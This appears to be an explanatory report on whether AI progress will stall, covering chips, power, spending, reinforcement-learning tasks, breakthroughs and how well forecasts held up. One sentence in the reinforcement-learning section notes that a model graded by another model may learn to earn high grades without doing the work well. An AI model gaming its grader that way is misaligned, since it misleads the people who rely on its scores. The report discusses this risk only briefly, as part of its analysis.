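By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 17 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. That total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. Growth in new capacity has slowed to 2.5-fold a year, from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Some suppliers are still speeding up. According to Epoch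 AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's TPU chips between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

The supply chain for AI chips depends on very few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. It prints the finest patterns on the chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies lead in the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A war over Taiwan could cut off most new chips at once, and nobody could replace the lost factories within a few years. TSMC has begun production in the United States, but the supply chain still depends on Taiwan.

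In normal times, the leading developers can still grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. By May 2026, the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, a sign that supply is already tight.

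Better design can partly make up for a shortage. An agent's speed depends on memory and on communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Electricity and grid connections

At the end of 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts, which is roughly New York state's peak demand and 2.2 times the capacity a year earlier. If capacity kept growing at that rate, it would reach nearly 700 gigawatts by the end of 2029. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so either the growth slows before then or the world builds power stations extraordinarily fast.

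More efficient chips can't quickly make up for a shortage of power. The best chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. If efficiency kept improving at that rate and the power supply didn't grow, the next tenfold increase in computation would take another decade.

A data centre also needs a connection to the grid, which can take years to approve and build. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. They can also build where there is spare power and split a training run across several sites, though splitting it requires fast links and more complicated software.

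Epoch estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so a company that wants one at the start of 2029 has to begin now. This lets outsiders see some shortages coming. The largest known site, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have that of 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of only a little over twofold a year, so developers would have to combine sites or use a larger share of each one to keep training compute growing fivefold a year.

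### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It took up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, which had been increasing their investment by about 70% a year.

Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the chip supply, quadrupling their computing power each year would require them to more than double their spending each year, even as chips improve. If spending started at 1% of today's world output in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach 16% in 2031. Epoch AI concludes that such growth in spending is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. It doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, because developers can still train new models with the chips they have.

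Revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. But the spending commitments are also large. Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

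If chips and buildings last five years, each trillion dollars the industry invests must bring in $200 billion a year to pay for itself. After five years of investing $1 trillion a year, the industry would need revenue of $1 trillion a year, before electricity, salaries or profit.

A loss of funding is the most likely cause of a sudden stall. The supply of text runs down over years, but investors can change their minds in a week, and a company still has to pay for its long-term contracts if its revenue falls short. The chips would still be usable after a crash. A bankrupt company's creditors would sell or rent them cheaply, and researchers might find computation easier to get for a while. The lasting harm would be slower growth in the stock of chips, as in the case of halved spending above.

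### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers don't publish how many scorable tasks they have for reinforcement learning, which makes this the hardest shortage to measure.

A task can be too easy as well as too hard. If a model's success rate on a task is 99%, all 16 attempts in a group will succeed 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from DeepSeek's method of comparing attempts within the group. Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, and developers have to keep finding harder ones. Harder tasks also tend to be longer. Sixteen attempts at a 12-hour task take 192 hours of an agent's time, compared with 16 minutes for a one-minute task, and may still produce just one comparison. METR has had difficulty finding long tasks for its own tests, which suggests that good ones are scarce.

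In programming and mathematics, software can generate an almost unlimited number of new tasks. It can add a bug to a working program for the model to fix, then run the tests, or give the model an unproved statement and check its proof with Lean. For other work, a second model can grade answers against a rubric, although the first model may learn to get high grades without doing the work well. Stanford HAI reports that synthetic data is more clearly useful in these later stages of training than in the first.

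A shortage of tasks with checkable answers would probably make progress uneven before slowing it down. Models could keep improving at proofs and code while their judgment about which experiment to run, or which employee to promote, hardly changed. Benchmarks might not show this kind of stall at all, because most of them consist of checkable tasks.

### Government action

A government could also interrupt development even if every input were plentiful. Unlike a shortage of text or power, a ban could start overnight and end just as quickly. About 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI, so a US law or court order could affect most of the world's supply. Local opposition may matter too. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres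 in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### Two reports from Stanford

Stanford's AI100 study asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, published in November 2026, credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but finds that it is running into limits on data and computation. The panel expects more progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning. It also says AI "is not yet paying its way", because the benefits don't yet show up in economic statistics or companies' returns.

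In April, Stanford HAI had reached what sounded like a different conclusion in its AI Index, that AI capability is not plateauing. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computing tasks, rose from 20% to 77.3% in about a year, and their success rate on cybersecurity problems rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. Progress elsewhere was patchier, and robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

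Both reports can be right because AI100's warning is about inputs and the Index's finding is about results. A developer who runs short of new text can use more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer, and scores keep rising. AI100 also describes this shift. The twelve takeaways in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) include the remark that, at the current pace, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did.

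The reports would conflict only if the newer methods ran into the same limits. Those methods also need computation, and the curves for reinforcement learning level off for any one model and method, so the shift may allow years of progress without removing the constraint. The Index's evidence covers only the past, so it can't rule this out. AI100's panel has its own reason to be cautious about forecasts. In November its chair, Michael Wooldridge, gave a talk (listed as Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*, 2026) on why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

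### Could AI researchers make up for the shortages?

AI that does AI research might find ways to get more from the same text, chips and electricity. Some people even expect each generation of AI to build a better successor in less time.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam argues that new ideas get harder to find and that keeping the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

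A simplified calculation, which is not Naam's own, shows what such weak feedback would mean. Suppose that every advance in AI leads AI to produce a further advance r times as large. The total is then

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

for r below 1. The process keeps itself going only if r reaches 1. If it is 5 to 10 times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and each advance brings only 11–25% extra in the end.

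The best reply is that AI can make up for a shortage without causing an explosion. Suppose that each year training computation grows fivefold and better methods make each unit three times as effective, for 15-fold growth in total. If growth in computation slowed to 2.5-fold, methods would have to improve sixfold a year to keep total growth the same, which is 1.6 times their previous pace on a logarithmic scale. If it slowed to 1.5-fold, methods would have to improve tenfold, or 2.1 times as fast. By the rough rule in the previous section, researchers would need to be about 3.4 times as productive in the first case and 6.4 times in the second. A real shortage would also leave them with less computation for experiments, so the actual requirements would be higher.

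After Naam wrote, METR published an estimate that work on well-specified tasks at Anthropic had become twice as fast, mostly thanks to AI. This suggests that the first case is within reach, but Anthropic's computing power was also growing quickly at the time. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

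AI could also ease the shortages by earning money to buy more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run but does a person's work and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. The profits buy more chips, which AI workers help to produce. This addresses the limits on hardware and finance, but it assumes that a chip can already replace a knowledge worker. If progress stalls before that point, there will be no such profits to spend on chips.

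Such a cycle would also be slow at first, because every round includes building factories and data centres. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so rounds are still far from that short. The paper also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date, so a cycle too slow for an explosion could still relieve the shortages.

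## Is another breakthrough needed, and how well have predictions about this held up?

If present methods lack something essential, companies could solve every shortage in the previous section and still be stuck until somebody worked out what was missing, which money can't reliably buy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the question of whether a breakthrough is needed "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the gains will carry over to tasks that are really new.

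### The case for a missing idea

Sarah Constantin's 2017 essay gives an early and unusually specific version of the argument that another breakthrough is needed. People can reason with statements such as "all men are mortal", which apply to every member of a category. To use that statement, a system has to know what counts as a man. A network trained on pictures of 64 × 64 pixels can group the ones that look alike, which gives it what Constantin calls a percept. A concept must still apply when the data change, for example when the pictures are upgraded to 128 × 128 pixels. In 2017 nobody knew how to build concepts into a learning system, or how to assign probabilities consistently to statements about whole categories. Constantin regarded neural networks as simplified probability models, and so expected that a problem nobody could solve with the general models would also be unsolved for the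 networks.

Networks might still learn concepts without anyone understanding how. Constantin thought this about as likely as finding a cure for cancer "by accident" in a huge pile of biological data.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because gradient descent often finds methods that its users never thought of. For example, Nanda's team found that a network trained to add had learned to use trigonometry, which nobody had designed into it. Language models also now write formal proofs, which contain many statements about all numbers or all functions.

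Constantin thought human-level AI was possible, but that reaching it within a century or so would take a conceptual breakthrough. Constantin's standard for a breakthrough was backpropagation, and by that standard the transformer was only a minor advance. Reasoning models are harder to place, but they are probably minor too, because they combine an existing kind of network with reinforcement learning, whose basic formula is decades old.

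Yet reasoning models sharply raised scores on the first ARC test and sped up growth in Epoch AI's index. An idea that is minor by Constantin's standard can evidently have a large effect. Constantin was right to doubt people who thought that even minor advances were unnecessary. It is still unclear whether AI needs a major one, and people may be tempted to decide whether an invention is major only after seeing what it does. A sceptic could avoid this by saying in advance what would count as major.

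*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an older essay, argues that deep learning researchers have proved sceptics wrong so often that they tend to dismiss every new objection and treat all problems as alike. More examples helped enormously with recognising images and speech, but complicated models barely beat simple regression at predicting things about people's lives, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. If a person's success at work depends on events that haven't happened yet, no new learning method can supply the missing information. Some failures that seem to call for a breakthrough may therefore be limits on what anyone can predict.

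### An age of research?

Ilya Sutskever, who had earlier argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding, gave the best-known recent version of the missing-idea argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He divided the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. He said that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. His main complaint was that models generalise badly, doing very well on tests but making surprising mistakes in practical use. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

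Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion to pursue this sort of research. His claim is hard to assess because he won't say what he thinks the missing part is. The prediction about scaling will be testable once training computation has grown a hundredfold. At fivefold growth a year, that takes 2.9 years from the date of the interview, or until the autumn of 2028.

Based on posts on Twitter, he also said that companies were spending more computation on reinforcement learning than on learning from text. If that is right, one easy source of progress has run out. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold added only 9% to the total computation of a training run when it made up 1% of the run, but the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5 when it makes up half.

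Coding agents had begun to change how programmers work at about the time of the interview, and within a year AI systems had proved famous conjectures. These results don't fit a simple story of exhausted scaling, but they are compatible with Sutskever's prediction of an age of research, which allowed for continued progress. Developers publish too little for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement in 2026 came from new ideas. Sutskever's complaint about generalisation is easier to check, and the gap between METR's results on checkable tasks and on tasks that need judgment suggests that he was at least partly right.

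### Many small improvements

The opposite view is that progress comes from many modest ideas rather than a single crucial one. Its main example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Participants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations. These changed the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the table of token vectors, attention, the precision of the arithmetic and much of the ordinary code. Since 1.138²¹ is about 15, each innovation made training only about 14% faster on average.

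Larger developers can also change the data and the chips, so they have even more places to look for improvements. Some apparent breakthroughs were also smaller steps than they seem. The transformer, for example, used attention, which researchers had applied to machine translation three years earlier, and skip connections, which they had developed separately.

The speedrun shows that small ideas can add up to a large reduction in training time. It is much weaker evidence that they can add up to a new ability, because every run has the same performance target. Reaching that target 15 times faster doesn't help with tasks that a model at that level can't do.

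Defenders of the breakthrough view also point out that aeroplanes didn't come from improving carriages, nor refrigerators from improving cold cellars. They expect that human-level AI will probably come from a line of research that is out of favour today, and that it will surprise people working on language models. They may be right about where the idea will come from, but that doesn't imply that progress will stall. Early refrigerators were poor and for a while competed with ice shipped from Maine. AI performance may likewise keep improving smoothly while the underlying method changes.

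Progress would stall only if the missing idea were also hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a stronger position, that present systems can't reach AGI and can't invent the design that would. If only the first claim is true, scaling could still lead to AGI indirectly, by producing AI systems that can do research and find the idea. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make the second claim less plausible, although a proof of a stated conjecture is easier to check than a choice of new research direction.

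### What researchers have said

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. At some point in the conversation, 75% said humanity would eventually build advanced AI. Of these, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, and 18% said more than 200. Some gave more than one answer, and 28% were very uncertain. About a quarter of all participants therefore expected it within 50 years. Another 22% thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead there.

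The researchers were selected at random, which makes this a better sample than most. But the conversations were mainly about risk and took place before ChatGPT came out. The researchers also gave their views on whether and when AI would reach human-like cognition, which is a separate question from whether scaling would be enough.

A later survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) did ask about scaling. It questioned 475 people for a report on the future of the field and found that 76% considered "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, 24 senior researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* paraphrases the scaling question as adding more computing power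 and data to current models, which is narrower than the original wording.

Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in companies, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered questions on reasoning and 31% answered questions on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% figure probably comes from far fewer than 475 people. Even if only 31% had answered the question behind that figure, the margin of error from chance would be just 7 points, so a majority of the people who chose this topic clearly had doubts. It's less clear that they represent the people who build the largest models.

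AAAI also didn't ask how much would have to change, and people could interpret "current approaches" differently. One person might include reinforcement learning, tools and proof checkers, while another might mean only larger networks trained on more text. They could give different answers even if they agreed about everything else.

AAAI also did not ask how soon researchers might find the missing ideas. Suppose they find one every five years on average, at random times. The chance of finding enough within five years is 63% if AI needs one idea and 8% if it needs three. Someone who thinks AI needs one idea and someone who thinks it needs three could both truthfully answer "very unlikely" to AAAI's question, but only the second has much reason to expect a long stall.

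In the same survey, 62% said that at least half of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques to reach human-level reasoning, which suggests that many respondents had a large change in mind. The survey predates the proofs and the ARC results, so their views may have changed. Cremer's earlier interviews found similar disagreement about which abilities were missing, and continual learning remains a plausible candidate.

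The most informative newer survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports when its panel expected AGI to arrive, as of April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

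The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Together, these answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date of 2047. A date of 2050 could reflect a long wait for new ideas, slow growth in chips, or doubts about the last few occupations, so the dates alone are weak evidence about whether a breakthrough is needed.

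### How the forecasts did

Nobody can check forecasts for 2050 yet, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of shorter-term forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, it would happen in six to 18 months.

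| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most of the panel: METR horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
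| Median AI researcher, December 2024: AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were the least accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected the progress that came. Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy" in 2025.

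Unlike most of the other forecasts, this failed one bears directly on the argument that another breakthrough is needed. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and many sceptics thought present methods would stall there. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics.

Todd's title slightly overstates the case, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews another group of forecasts, in which the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated computer use, predicting 60% on a test where models reached 72.6%. They overestimated progress on fixing software bugs, predicting 88% on a test where the best score was 81%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

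In April 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within three years. Assessing their own work, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they had predicted moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, and an update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At that speed, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

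Some bold predictions did much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among the five predictions it had settled by September. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its score doesn't measure how optimists do in general. But together with Todd's results, it suggests that forecasters have underestimated how fast test scores would rise and often overestimated how fast AI would affect jobs. Most of Todd's fellow forecasters, however, were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Slow adoption could explain the small effect, and so could AI's lack of some ability that the tests don't measure.

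Forecasters also haven't always erred in the same direction. In 2016 a survey asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds their forecasts about right overall. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concludes that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both can be true, because writing essays earlier than forecast and folding laundry later than forecast cancel out in an average. Todd's evidence also covers a single 18-month period, and one mistake about the general pace of progress could have caused most of the misses in it.

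Forecasters were also overconfident. *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025) describes a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, for which people gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them. About 90% would have contained the result if people's confidence had been justified.

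### Changing direction

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have published several forecasts. Their forecasts mostly moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, when only Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI coder that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next revision, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was only slightly earlier.

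A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance today, but is sure they will give it 50% next year, ought to say 50% now. The swings in both directions are therefore mildly reassuring. They also show how much even forecasts of events decades away depend on the latest few models.

### Trends or the difficulty of the task?

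Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two ways of forecasting AI. Forecasters can extend past trends, or they can estimate how hard a task is in itself, given the brain's resources, the available data and how hard it is to get feedback. Erdil thinks extending trends works better for tasks that AI can already do a little, and estimating difficulty works better for tasks it can't do at all.

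People who extend trends tend to imagine future AI as a better version of today's. In the mid-2010s, when supervised learning dominated the field, economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. The economist Daron Acemoglu made what Erdil considers the same mistake in 2024. He combined an estimate that language models could affect 20% of work with another that automation would pay for itself in 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. With savings of about 15% on those tasks, AI would raise output by less than 1% in ten years. The arithmetic is reasonable for current language models, but it leaves out every task that later systems might learn to do.

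Erdil's alternative starts from the brain, which performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so roughly 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a human-level system. The largest known training run used about 500 times as many. Developers also have enough data for most tasks. Erdil therefore concludes that they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's, which is a quantitative version of the missing-idea argument.

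Evolution found such an algorithm, and physics limits the useful computation it can have used to about 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil supposes that people have so far spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total, and that this will grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between the present total and evolution's limit, then

chance of success by 2030 = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

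using the higher starting figure. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same formula would give 60%. The formula also treats invention as a search in which only the amount of computation matters, so it can't account for a promising idea or a dead end. It does work well as a check against assuming that an ability is far away just because no current system has it.

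Erdil also used this reasoning to argue that science would be easier to automate than many people thought. Evolution has had a very long time to improve seeing and moving but hardly any to improve scientific reasoning, so people probably do it inefficiently. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that prediction well. A trend in earlier test scores would not have shown that a model could prove something nobody had proved before.

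Extrapolating trends worked better for the test scores themselves, provided the forecaster chose the right trend. Todd blames his low forecasts partly on hedging between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one after it, and partly on expecting scores to rise in a straight line. On an S-shaped curve like the one behind Epoch AI's index, steady progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each year. FrontierMath scores were 2% just before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and 24% just after. Scores reached 40.7% over the following year. Measured from 2%, that rise multiplies the odds by 34, and nine more months at the same rate would bring the score to 91%. Measured from 24%, it only about doubles the odds, and the same method predicts 55%. The actual score was 94%, so the forecast that treated o3's jump as part of the trend was more accurate, though few people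 had good grounds to treat it that way at the time.
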